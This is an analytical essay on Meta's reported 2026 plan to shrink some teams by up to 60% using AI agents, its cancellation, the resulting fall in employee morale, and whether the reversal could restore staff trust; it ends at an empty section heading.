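# Morale and the "mercenary culture" claim at Meta after its abandoned plan to cut teams by 60%

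## The plan, its cancellation and who reported them

In the free issue of *The Pulse* on 3 September 2026, Gergely Orosz argued that Meta was creating a "mercenary" culture among its staff. *The Pulse* is the industry news series of Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, which covers big technology companies and startups from the point of view of senior engineers and engineering managers. Orosz wrote that more of the people who stay at Meta are "in it for the money and little else". Orosz reasoned that everyone there knows they could be laid off whenever AI becomes good enough to do their job, so it makes sense to earn as much as possible in the meantime.

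The article responded to a Reuters investigation published on 26 August, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Reuters had uncovered scenarios inside Meta for cutting many teams by as much as 60% and giving much of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little human direction. Meta had scheduled the restructuring in two waves. In the first, in May 2026, it dismissed about a tenth of its staff. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called off planning for the second wave the night before those layoffs.

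Meta cut about a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023 and then, by Orosz's account, hired so fast that headcount was back at its 2022 level by 2025. The 2026 cuts, though, came when revenue and profit were at record levels and Meta was turning towards AI. Zuckerberg had announced that turn in January, when he told investors to expect "the year that AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work" and said that Meta was "flattening teams", according to The Star's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (April 2026).

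### Project OT

Zuckerberg and his senior managers worked out the plan the same month, at their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. They code-named it Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Meta would become an "AI native" company, in which agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees and small, "talent-dense" groups of people would supervise the agents.

Zuckerberg later explained the hurry to staff at a company meeting. He said that "our top people" had worried in January and February that Meta would adapt too slowly, according to remarks that Reuters reported on 2 July and that the blogger Eshu Marneedi (2026) quotes in *Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective*. Executives were then "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Orosz has another explanation, which he calls a hunch. He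 thinks Zuckerberg fears that some startup will do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace, the social network it overtook in 2008.

Meta probably faced some pressure to change so radically, although Orosz thinks it faced "zero pressure", given its $228 billion in annual revenue and $68 billion in profit. *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters investigation in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, puts Meta's planned 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at $130 billion or more, which analysts estimate would use up the year's operating cash. Meta itself listed cost-cutting among the aims of Project OT.

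Meta modelled the new structure on much younger companies. In 2025 Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, visited Asia and admired startups there that had built their organisation charts around AI. Executives also set up pilot projects and commissioned research into how AI startups organise themselves. Gleit told Reuters that practices in Meta's Singapore office had "inspired some of the teams in California and New York", and that many of the ideas had come from the bottom up.

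An internal post titled "AI-Native Playbook" set out the target. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work with AI*, a pod of three to five people would replace a product team of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the job title "builder". One unit head would oversee 30 to 50 of them, layers of middle management would be removed, and "agent-assisted analysis" would set daily priorities. Human-resources staff and "AI systems" would support the unit heads. Meta declined to explain what "AI systems" meant, but said that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions. At least 11 units had pods by June.

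Orosz grants that a very small team can decide faster and spend less time keeping its members informed, especially if all of them are senior. But he argues that a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns to answer alarms from live systems, needs six or more people. If one member of a five-person pod is on holiday, another is ill and a third is at an appointment, only two people are left to do everything. He also says that small teams have less spare time for new ideas and fewer colleagues to learn from. The startups that Meta admired had been small from the beginning or had grown slowly, so they did not have to lose most of a team's knowledge within a year to reach that size.

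### What the 60% referred to

Meta executives "explored" cutting some teams by up to 60% in scenario-planning exercises, two people told Reuters. That figure counted everyone who would leave a team, including those who moved elsewhere in Meta, so it does not measure how many would have left the company. Some employees would be offered roles in new units and others would lose their jobs. Meta would also close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers.

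The 60% figure also doesn't match the pods exactly. A 60% cut would leave four people from a team of ten, or one pod, and eight from a team of twenty, or two pods. Replacing the team of twenty with a single pod would have required a cut of at least 75%.

Reuters found a lower number for layoffs across the company. One human-resources executive projected that they would be as big as or bigger than the cuts of around 25% three years earlier. A 25% cut to a workforce of nearly 80,000 would be some 20,000 people. Orosz guesses at a higher figure, writing, "I suspect a 30-40% company-wide layoff was planned." That is compatible with the executive's projection, but the Reuters documents as reported contain no such figure. Meta says that its leaders cancelled the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs, so there may not have been a final number.

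The two publications also describe Meta's intent differently. Reuters wrote that Meta "explored" the cuts, and the summary line on RealClearInvestigations' *How Zuckerberg's Plan to Replace Workers with AI Imploded* (2026) uses the same word. Orosz wrote in his headline that Meta "wanted" to reduce teams by 60%, and in the article that leadership "intended" to. He bases this on an internal presentation that Reuters obtained, which compares "traditional" teams with "AI-native" ones. The presentation is decent evidence that people at Meta had worked out what such a team would look like, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg had approved a 60% cut for any particular team.

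In its reply to Reuters, Meta acknowledged Project OT, the two waves and the 60% scenarios, but disputed how far the plan had got. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign team structures and shift staff into priority areas such as producing training data for its AI models. Meta said the 60% applied only to certain teams, that several major units were outside the exercise, and that it never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce. It also said redeployment was always an option in place of layoffs. Outlook Business quotes Meta as saying it had asked some teams for "a scenario planning exercise" and "didn't move forward with every scenario". The company declined to name the teams or to make Zuckerberg available for comment.

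"Scenario planning exercise" seems a fair description of the 60% figure but a poor one of the project as a whole. Planning documents set months for both waves, the first wave took place on schedule, and the pods remained after Meta cancelled the second.

### From the first leaks to the May layoffs

Meta's employees learned about the plan in pieces, often from the press. In March, Reuters reported that the company was preparing to lay off 20% or more of its workforce, which Meta dismissed as "speculative". On 17 April, Reuters' *Meta targets May 20 for first wave of layoffs* (2026) reported that the first round was planned for 20 May and would cut about 10% of staff, or close to 8,000 people. More cuts would follow in the second half of the year. Reuters' sources said the timing and size of those later cuts were undecided, and that executives might adjust them as AI capabilities developed.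 The 60% scenarios and the choice of November were not yet public.

Meta announced the 10% cut to its staff in an April memo. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) describes a second memo, which Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, sent on 18 May, two days before the layoffs. Gale wrote that about 7,000 employees would move into new groups working on AI products, including agents and apps. The new structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams", and she expected it to make the work "more rewarding".

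Zuckerberg stopped the planning for November on the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs. The May layoffs went ahead at the size Reuters' sources had given a month earlier. A company spokesperson confirmed on 20 May that Meta had notified the people affected, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). In a memo the same day, Zuckerberg told the remaining employees that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs that year, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026). In total, Meta dismissed or transferred about 15,000 people, close to a fifth of its staff.

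The forced transfers matter as much to Orosz's argument as the dismissals do, and he mentions them in nearly everything he has published about Meta in 2026. He writes that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to data labelling and similar work, which produces examples for AI models to learn from. His percentage covers only engineers and appears to come from his own contacts, whereas the official figure of 7,000 covers employees of all kinds, some of whom were going to product groups, according to Gale's memo. Orosz also reports that some teams shrank by 30–40% even without the second wave and struggled with the workload afterwards.

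How much Zuckerberg gave up on 19 May is debatable. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* says he abandoned "or at least paused" the second wave. His promise to staff covered only company-wide layoffs in 2026, which left room for cuts in single teams at any time and a larger round in 2027.

### Why Zuckerberg changed course

Reuters could not determine what prompted the reversal, but it described three pressures on Zuckerberg by that point. Employees were in "open revolt", convinced that the AI programme was partly meant to replace them. Internal data suggested that the agents were not producing the productivity gains assumed in the plan. Some investors were questioning what Meta had to show for its enormous spending on AI.

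Other outlets have tended to present this list as an explanation. Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*, a forum post with a long extract from the investigation, opens by describing the revolt and the disappointing gains as "leading Zuckerberg to scrap" the second wave. The extract itself makes no such causal claim. Politis opens the same way but notes at the end that Reuters could not establish the cause.

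None of the three explanations is implausible. Staff were visibly angry before 19 May. If their anger was the cause, it is a little odd that Meta cancelled the cuts planned for six months later but went ahead with those due the next morning. However, a layoff of 8,000 people is hard to halt with hours to go, while one planned for November is easy to cancel.

The productivity explanation best fits what Zuckerberg himself has said. In July he told staff that the development of agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months, a period that begins around early March. But the figures the press usually quotes for the shortfall come from a post that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in June, after the decision. The information Zuckerberg had in May is not public. Investors' doubts could have counted for or against the plan, because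 a company criticized for its spending has a reason to avoid more upheaval and also a reason to save on salaries.

The reason Meta cancelled the second wave matters to its remaining employees. If the revolt stopped it, employees have some power to stop another. If the agents' poor results stopped it, the case for cuts returns as soon as the agents improve, and Zuckerberg said in July that he expected benefits within three to six months.

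### What the two reports rest on

Katie Paul reported the investigation for Reuters. She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and spoke to more than 20 people with knowledge of the company. Some of the investigation's claims have more support than others.

| Claim | What Reuters cites | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| Agents would take over much daily work, under small human teams | One planning document and three people | Acknowledges Project OT and the redesign of teams |
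| Many teams might shrink by up to 60% | Two people; the summary line also cites internal documents | Confirms it as a scenario for certain teams |
| Layoffs would match or exceed the earlier 25% | One document, with one executive's projection | Says it cancelled the second wave before working out a total |
| Waves in May and November | Internal planning documents | Confirms two waves |
| Planning for November stopped on 19 May | One document | Confirms that it cancelled the second wave |

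Meta has confirmed the outline of the plan, so it is about as well established as reporting on a company's private deliberations can be. The 25% projection is the least reliable of the figures, because it came from a single executive before anything was final.

Orosz's September article relies on Reuters for its facts about Project OT and adds what he has heard from teams that lost key engineers to the reassignments. An earlier article by him on resignations at Meta draws on conversations with engineers. Seven of them, all staff or principal engineers (senior grades at Meta), had given notice and were then offered shares to stay. Others were interviewing elsewhere, had accepted a job at a startup, or had planned to leave but agreed to wait until the end of the year.

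These people know Meta's teams from the inside, and Orosz says he confirmed several of their stories, but they are not a representative group. Engineers who have just resigned are likely to be critical of Meta, and contented ones have less reason to talk to a newsletter. Orosz is not neutral either, because he ends the earlier article by urging other companies to hire from Meta and reminding its engineers how much in demand they are. But he writes that he had long had a generally positive view of Meta's engineering culture, so his criticism in 2026 is a change of mind rather than an old grudge.

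The order in which the articles came out affects what the "mercenary" claim can mean. On 7 May, before the layoffs, Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* that Meta was forcing engineers into data labelling. In a long article on 16 June, Orosz dated the end of Meta's "high-performance engineering org" to around April. Two days later, a follow-up by Orosz (2026) in *The Pulse* added that teams outside engineering had lost more than 10% of their people. The argument about mercenaries appears in the article on resignations in *The Pulse*, which Orosz sent to paying subscribers in mid-August and released to everyone on 20 August. Reuters published its investigation on 26 August. Orosz sent his response to subscribers the next day and released the free version on 3 September.

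Orosz made the claim in mid-August, before anyone had reported the 60% scenarios that made it widely relevant. He based it on the May layoffs and the forced reassignment. He wrote that Meta had treated its engineers as "commodities" between March and June, moving them between teams without explaining why or asking what they preferred, and that this left them little reason to stay except money or a visa. The September article keeps that conclusion and adds another reason for it, which is that engineers expect to be replaced because leaders who have considered cuts this deep may do so again.

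The effects of the dismissals and transfers need separate evidence from those of the 60% scenarios. The dismissals and transfers could affect people as soon as they happened, but the scenarios could hardly have affected many people before 26 August. The scenarios therefore cannot explain the fall in favourable sentiment from 74% to 55% in Meta's internal Pulse survey, which Reuters disclosed in the same investigation. Fear of a second round of dismissals might explain part of the fall, because employees had been reading about one since April.

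## How morale fell between March and July 2026

Favourable sentiment among Meta employees fell from 74% to 55% between two readings of the company's internal Pulse survey. Most of the other evidence about morale is leaked recordings, internal posts and anonymous interviews, so conclusions about morale depend heavily on the survey result.

Published summaries of the Reuters investigation do not give the dates of the two readings, the wording of the questions, the response rate or a breakdown by team or country. "Favourable" could describe the answers to one question about the company or an average over many. The Next Web and TechSpot attribute the figures to a "half-year" survey. If Meta compared two consecutive half-yearly readings, which the summaries do not confirm, the 74% would date from around the turn of the year and the 55% from around the middle of 2026, so part of the fall could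 have come before March.

Around the time Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, *Does Facebook Make the World Better?*, by Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel in The Information, reported that 50% of employees in an earlier round of the same survey believed the company made the world better. Those employees were judging Meta's effect on society, not their own working lives, so the 55% in 2026 does not show an improvement.

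The share of favourable answers fell by 19 points, or about a quarter, and more than half of all answers were still favourable when Reuters described staff as being in "open revolt". The revolt was real, but the people who posted, signed petitions and spoke to reporters were probably angrier than the average employee.

### The leak and the month of waiting

The first shock came on 13 March, when Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on leaked plans for layoffs of 20% or more. Meta had nearly 79,000 employees at the end of December, according to The Business Standard's *Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount*, so a 20% cut would have eliminated almost 16,000 jobs. The report attributed the planned cuts to the cost of AI infrastructure and the efficiency that Meta expected from "AI-assisted workers", so employees had reason to connect layoffs with AI from the start.

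Nobody's daily work changed that day. But top executives had already told other senior leaders to start planning to shrink their organisations, so some managers knew more than their staff. According to TechSpot, executives largely avoided discussing the reports with ordinary employees and told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. Employees replied to executives' posts on the internal network with pictures of elephants, presumably a reference to "the elephant in the room".

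Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, calls the month between the April announcement and the May layoffs a "waiting game". Everyone knew how many people would be laid off and on what day, but not who. Employees tried to work out what might protect them. Orosz wondered whether engineers Meta was moving to data labelling might be safer than those on product teams, though he called this speculation. Engineers also learned that managers would look at their token counts, a measure of AI tool use, in performance reviews.

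Some British employees waited longer because Meta had to complete a consultation before it could dismiss them. By mid-June, Orosz was hearing that several infrastructure and security teams in the UK, which had expected cuts for about two months, would lose no engineers.

### Recording keystrokes and mouse movements

Also in April, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents to operate a computer as a person does.

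Employees could not opt out of the system. Orosz asked what would happen when someone logged into a bank account or wrote a private email at work, and objected that Meta had consulted nobody beforehand. He understands from engineers that Meta did not introduce the system in the UK because of UK data protection rules.

Bosworth had described in a memo a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Many employees therefore saw the software as a way to teach a machine their jobs, and it arrived in the same weeks that Meta was deciding whom to dismiss. Zuckerberg defended the programme to staff by saying that models improve by observing "really smart people". Wired reported the remark, and The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) quotes it.

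The protest moved offline on 12 May, about a week before the layoffs, when flyers appeared in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet-paper dispensers at several US offices. The flyers carried the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" (Paul, 2026, for Reuters) and a call for staff to sign an online petition. They also cited the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects employees who organise to improve their conditions. The Next Web reported that a unionisation drive was under way in the UK. Paul called the flyers the most visible sign so far of a "nascent labor movement" at Meta.

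More than 1,600 employees, about 2% of the workforce, signed the petition. This figure probably understates the opposition, because signing a protest against management around the time of a layoff is risky. Meta allowed short pauses and exemptions from 2 June and suspended the programme on 22 June, after some of its data became accessible to all staff.

### Forced reassignment

The transfers changed people's working days the most. In March Meta set up a unit called Applied AI to support the researchers who build its models. Its head, Maher Saba, reports to Bosworth. Transfers into the unit were mandatory, according to a memo from Saba that Reuters saw and The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* (2026) describes. From late April, according to Orosz, product engineering teams had to give up a fixed share of their engineers. Those forced to transfer began to call themselves draftees.

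Forced assignments would have annoyed employees anywhere, but at Meta they also broke with a long-standing custom. The company had hired most engineers without assigning them to a team. They spent six weeks in a "bootcamp", did small pieces of work for several teams and then chose one, and they could move again later without much trouble. Orosz says this system began to fade around 2024, but engineers who had been at Meta for at least two years were used to choosing what they worked on.

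In the new unit, engineers mostly write exercises for AI models. The work has four steps:

1. The engineer thinks up a programming task for a model to do.
2. The engineer writes automated tests that confirm whether a solution works.
3. The engineer packs all of this into a Docker container, a self-contained software environment that runs in the same way on different machines.
4. The engineer reads the code that the model writes, often comparing the output of several models, and gives feedback on it.

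Simpler labelling also exists, such as making a website and judging whether it looks good, but Orosz says that it is less frequent.

The work needs engineers because a badly written test can pass faulty code, which the model may then learn to produce. Someone who cannot program would also struggle to explain why one working solution is better than another. Orosz reports that outside vendors offer developers $100 an hour or more for this kind of task.

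Most of the engineers Orosz spoke to found it hard to stay motivated because the work, though skilled, soon became repetitive. They had been building products for hundreds of millions of people and now could not see what their work achieved. They also expected that doing it for long would hurt their careers, and Orosz remarks that nobody was adding "data labeling at Meta" to their LinkedIn profile. One employee told Wired that the unit was "literally the gulag" and complained of barely interacting with anyone. Managers could offer little help, since some in Applied AI had close to 50 people reporting to them. Some employees also believed that the exercises would help automate their own jobs.

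One engineer inside the unit disagreed, finding the work motivating and interesting. This engineer varied the technologies used in the tasks, set personal challenges, and expected more ordinary software engineering after the training phase. One account is little evidence of how many others felt that way, but it suggests that the tasks were bearable for someone with enough freedom in how to do them. Orosz also points out that the reassigned engineers had kept their jobs and salaries.

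In his September article, Orosz writes that some of the teams they left had lost key engineers, the only people who understood particular systems. Those who remained had to keep the same products running without them.

### How many engineers Meta moved

Reports of the transfers give percentages from 16% to 50%. They can all be roughly right, because they cover different groups.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Where it comes from |
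|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 people | Employees of all kinds who moved to new AI groups | Gale's memo of 18 May |
| About 6,500 people | Engineers and product managers in Applied AI | Wired |
| 4,000–5,000 engineers | Software engineers in that unit | Orosz, June |
| 16–20% | Those engineers as a share of about 25,000 at Meta | Calculated from Orosz's figures |
| 20–30% | Engineers on infrastructure and product teams | Orosz, September |
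| 30–50% | Engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams | Orosz, June |

The first two counts probably describe many of the same people. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* says the reshuffle of 7,000 people "fed" Applied AI. Orosz calls the unit Agent Data Optimisation, but he describes the same work and gives the same size, about 6,500.

The percentages differ because some teams lost many engineers and others lost few or none. If 4,500 engineers moved, and all of them came from teams that lost 30–50% of their engineers, those teams would have had between 9,000 and 15,000 engineers beforehand, and the remaining 10,000 or more engineers at Meta would have stayed where they were. If the teams lost 20–30% instead, they would have had between 15,000 and 22,500 engineers beforehand.

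One engineer in five or six is the better estimate for Meta as a whole, which neither range can describe. The summary line of Orosz's September article refers to moving "20-30% of engineers", which would mean 5,000 to 7,500 people, above nearly all of the range he estimated in June. The next sentence limits the figure to infrastructure and product teams, where it is plausible.

### The May layoffs

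Many teams had already lost engineers to the transfers before the May layoffs. Instagram's Trust and Safety team, whose work includes handling security breaches, lost around half its staff to layoffs and transfers to data labelling, according to people who spoke to Orosz. Meta's second-quarter filing listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, but The Next Web notes that this still included about 8,000 people who were leaving. Without them, Meta had roughly 67,500.

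The employees who stayed spent more time on emergencies. Major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%, according to internal data that Politis cites from Reuters. The layoffs were part of the reason, because smaller teams with less experience take longer to fix problems. But infrastructure teams had also reported warning signs as early as March, and AI agents were causing disruptions of their own.

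Some employees also doubted that Meta had chosen fairly whom to dismiss. Twenty-six have sued the company, alleging that its AI systems targeted workers on medical leave.

### Open dissent

Employees had been complaining for months before the flyers appeared. After the news about the tracking software, they flooded the internal network with posts, and some confronted Bosworth because he was overseeing the AI transformation. One later posted a picture from the television comedy *The Office* with the caption "0 days since our last nonsense". There were also many negative posts about the AI reorganisation on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees.

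The best-known outburst came in the second week of June, during a livestreamed presentation open to thousands of employees. Someone interrupted, swearing about "being the company's bitch", and asked the hosts to tell a particular AI executive that he was "a piece of shit". Wired heard a recording, and three current employees told the magazine that dissatisfaction with Applied AI was widespread. The recording is good evidence that the incident happened but weaker evidence of how common such anger was. Still, an employee who does this in front of thousands of colleagues, three weeks after a layoff, is either desperate or expects some of them to sympathize.

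Senior executives did not dispute that conditions were bad. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, spoke at a meeting for Instagram staff the same week, and Wired also heard a recording of it. He described a "difficult" and "brutal" environment and the "insanity of this company", and compared the staff's work to "running a marathon in the middle of a hailstorm" while teammates were replaced and the company recorded everyone. Orosz takes this as an admission that the executives above Cox had created the mess, but that goes further than the quoted remarks, in which Cox blamed no one by name.

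Bosworth had said on 2 June, at an internal question session called "Tuesdays with Boz", that morale was maybe "not the worst it's ever been in 20 years here" but "it's definitely up there", according to a Business Insider report that IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'* quotes. He joined in 2006, so he could compare it with two decades of his own experience at the company. His admission is more credible because he was in charge of much of what employees were angry about and so had good reason to play the problem down.

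In a memo later that month, he wrote that Meta had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" and had "undermined the trust" that employees had in the value of their expertise and in their career growth, according to Asianet Newsable, citing Wired. He was criticising how Meta had explained the reorganisation and supported people through it, though several accounts say he called the reorganisation itself atrocious. Zuckerberg made a similarly limited concession in a June memo, acknowledging that the changes had "caused distress".

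### Earlier low points

Bosworth called 2018 "probably the worst" period for morale, according to PetaPixel's *Meta is Increasing the Snack Budget After Staff Morale Plummets* (2026). That year, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. Employees had to defend the company to outsiders in 2018, but their complaints in 2026 were mostly about how it treated them.

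The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 are a closer comparison. Meta laid off 11,000 people in the first round and reportedly another 4,000 in April 2023. *Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of shattering the ‘morale and confidence’* (Prakash, 2023) quotes an employee who told Zuckerberg in an internal chat that he had "shattered the morale and confidence in leadership of many high performers" and asked why they should stay. Employees were therefore making much the same complaint three years before Project OT.

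Those earlier cuts removed about a quarter of the staff, compared with a tenth in May 2026. Yet in the remarks the press quotes, Bosworth cited 2018, before those cuts, as a time when morale was worse. If his ranking is right, the number of dismissals alone cannot explain how low morale was in 2026. However, this is one executive's impression, and comparable Pulse readings from 2018 and 2023 would be much better evidence.

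### Separating the causes

By a rough estimate, the transfers to Applied AI could have directly caused at most about seven points of the fall in the Pulse survey score. The reassigned employees made up about a tenth of Meta's staff. The estimate assumes that the score is simply the share of employees with a favourable view, that 74% of the reassigned group had such a view beforehand, like everyone else, and that all of them then turned against the company. The other 12 points would have to come from people who kept their old jobs, outside the unit that got the most attention. Some of those people had lost close colleagues to Applied AI, so the transfers may also have lowered morale indirectly.

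The tracking software affected many more people than the transfers did, and the layoffs threatened nearly everyone. No published source shows how many points sentiment fell because of the software or the layoffs. A breakdown by country would help separate the two effects, because British employees faced possible layoffs but apparently were not tracked. If sentiment fell much less in the UK than in the US, the software would be a likely reason.

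Fear of a second round of layoffs surely contributed to the fall in morale, but the worst public scenes came after 20 May, when Zuckerberg promised no more company-wide layoffs that year. Bosworth made his remark about morale 13 days later, and the livestream outburst followed the week after. The complaints that Wired collected from Applied AI in June were about pointless work and the way Meta had assembled the unit. Employees may not have believed Zuckerberg, but they were also unhappy about many things his promise did not address.

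The fear of being replaced by AI is the hardest cause to isolate because it made the others worse. Even without knowing of the 60% scenarios, employees could see that Meta expected AI to make them more efficient, recorded how they used their computers, and ordered thousands of engineers to write training exercises for its models. Employees would have seen the recording software as an invasion of privacy and the exercises as boring anyway, but many also thought they were helping to build the system that would replace them.

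## Whether cancelling the cuts could restore trust

Zuckerberg removed a real danger when he cancelled the November cuts, but he probably could not fully restore employees' trust. Employees who trust management expect it not to harm them even when it would gain by doing so. Project OT gave them reason to doubt this, and they still had that reason after the cuts were cancelled.

### How employees might interpret a cancelled plan

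Employees can't observe their leaders' intentions, so they infer them from what the leaders do. Leaders who would replace staff as soon as AI allowed it are more likely than others to draw up a plan for deep cuts, so an employee who learns of such a plan has reason to think worse of them. Cancelling the plan is evidence in the leaders' favour, but the evidence is weak if leaders who want to replace staff also cancel fairly often, for example because the technology isn't ready.

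The effect is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 30% chance that management would replace staff whenever AI allowed it, and pictures 1,000 companies in the same position:

1. At 300 of the companies, the leaders would replace staff whenever AI allowed it. At the other 700, they would not.
2. Of the 300, 90% draw up a plan for deep cuts, which makes 270 companies. Of the 700, only 20% do, which makes 140. The employee's own company has such a plan, so it is one of these 410. The chance that its leaders would replace staff is now 270 in 410, or about 66%.
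3. Leaders who would replace staff cancel the plan 60% of the time (162 companies), and the others cancel 90% of the time (126 companies). The employee's company is one of these 288, so the chance is 162 in 288, or about 56%.

The employee ends well above the original 30%, although nobody lost a job in the cancelled round. In odds, the employee starts at 3 to 7. The plan multiplies the odds by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%) and the cancellation multiplies them by two-thirds (60% divided by 90%), which leaves them at 9 to 7. The cancellation would have to divide the odds by 4.5 to undo the plan completely.

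The order in which the news arrives does not change the result. This matters at Meta because the 60% scenarios and the halt to planning both became public on 26 August, when Reuters published *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*.

The 56% is an estimate of what the leaders would do if they could, not of the chance of losing a job soon. The risk of a company-wide layoff in November 2026 fell sharply, so an employee could feel safer for the rest of the year and still trust management less than before.

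Other assumptions give other results, and some of them reverse the conclusion:

| Change to the example | Estimate after the plan | Estimate after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 66% | 56% |
| Leaders who would not replace staff draw up such plans 60% of the time | 39% | 30% |
| Leaders who would not replace staff draw up such plans 80% of the time | 33% | 24% |
| Leaders who would replace staff cancel only 20% of the time | 66% | 30% |
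| Leaders who would replace staff cancel only 10% of the time | 66% | 18% |
| Both kinds of leaders are equally likely to cancel | 66% | 66% |

Meta's defence is in effect that ordinary companies routinely draw up such plans. According to Politis, Meta told Reuters that it had not carried out every scenario and that "it was never assumed we would". Large companies do make many plans they never carry out. If companies with no wish to replace anyone made such plans 60% of the time, the cancellation would return the employee's estimate to exactly 30%, where it started. If they made them more than 60% of the time, the employee should end up trusting management more than at the start.

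That rate seems high for a plan like this one. The best-known corporate scenarios, which Pierre Wack described in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), helped Shell prepare for a jump in oil prices that it could not control. Meta's executives were planning for a decision of their own. They had also set up pods, scheduled two waves of layoffs and carried out the first, which makes their plan harder to dismiss than a spreadsheet of possible cuts.

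How much the cancellation should reassure employees depends on why Zuckerberg cancelled the cuts. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, says he did so because AI agents underdelivered, a firmer claim than Reuters makes. If Stan is right, leaders eager to replace staff would have cancelled as readily as anyone else, and the employee's estimate should stay at 66%. If the agents could already have supported the cuts, cancelling was expensive and leaders eager to replace staff would seldom have done it, so the estimate would fall a long way.

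The example also assumes an employee who had heard nothing beforehand. By August, Meta's staff had been reading about layoffs and AI for five months, and many had already concluded that the company wanted to replace them. The scenarios were only partly new to these people and should have changed their estimates less than the example suggests.

### What some engineers expected

Invented numbers are not evidence of what anyone at Meta believed, and there is little real evidence. An AI infrastructure engineer told Orosz that they had put their chance of being dismissed in May at 50%, five times the share of staff Meta dismissed. The engineer kept the job but still thought that "surely Zuck will do another round in 2027". The cancellation seems to have changed little for this engineer except the year in which they expected the next layoff.

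The engineer's reason was that Meta still had too many people. That has nothing to do with AI agents, and an employee could have concluded it from the cuts of 2022 and 2023 alone. Some of the distrust that people now connect with Project OT may therefore predate it, and no decision about the project could remove that part.

A few weeks after warning British staff of possible layoffs, Meta also told a "good chunk" of them that they were no longer at risk. Orosz points out that they had already started looking for other jobs. Someone who has spoken to other employers still has those contacts after the notice is withdrawn, and may leave even if the withdrawal repairs their opinion of management.

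### Whether the reversal showed that management listens

Employees' trust may depend as much on whether their leaders respond to them as on what they think those leaders intend. Cancelling the cuts after months of protest could look like a response.

Psychologists have good evidence that people value being heard. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), students worked towards a goal set by the experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke when it was too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

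Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that a fair procedure affected people's reactions more when the outcome was unfavourable. This suggests that Meta had the most to gain from a fair process in the spring, when it was dismissing some people and transferring others without consulting them.

The lawsuit by 26 employees over the dismissals also concerns fair process and covers medical, parental and family leave, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026). If a court accepts their allegations, employees will have a reason to distrust Meta that cancelling a later round of cuts cannot remove, because it concerns how Meta carried out the first.

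Zuckerberg could earn credit for listening only if employees knew that he had listened. He told them on 20 May that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. Three months later, they learned from Reuters that he had stopped planning the cuts only the night before that announcement. Reuters could not establish whether the protests had influenced him, so employees who wanted to believe that management had heard them had to assume it.

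### The "speculative" report

Meta had also made its later assurances harder to believe when it called Reuters' March report, of layoffs of 20% or more, "speculative".

That was defensible in a narrow sense, because Meta dismissed about 10% of employees in May, half of what Reuters had reported. But the report was right about the important part, because Meta's leaders had been working on the restructuring since January. *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported in June that the overhaul would affect about 20% of employees, including transfers.

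A denial is informative only if a company is less likely to issue it when the story is true. After May, employees knew that Meta would call a report speculative while planning large layoffs, so another such statement should reassure them very little. They have the same reason, though a weaker one, to discount its August statement that it never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce.

*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) suggests that this kind of damage lasts. In the experiment, participants played a repeated game in which they could pass money to a partner, who could return some of it or keep it all. Trust recovered when a selfish partner began to cooperate, but it never recovered fully if the partner had also deceived them, even after a promise, an apology and a run of cooperative moves. The findings may not apply well to Meta, because the game involved small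 sums rather than careers and "speculative" was more evasive than plainly false. Still, if employees felt deceived in March, good behaviour since then would repair less trust than Zuckerberg might hope.

### Research on broken promises and insecurity

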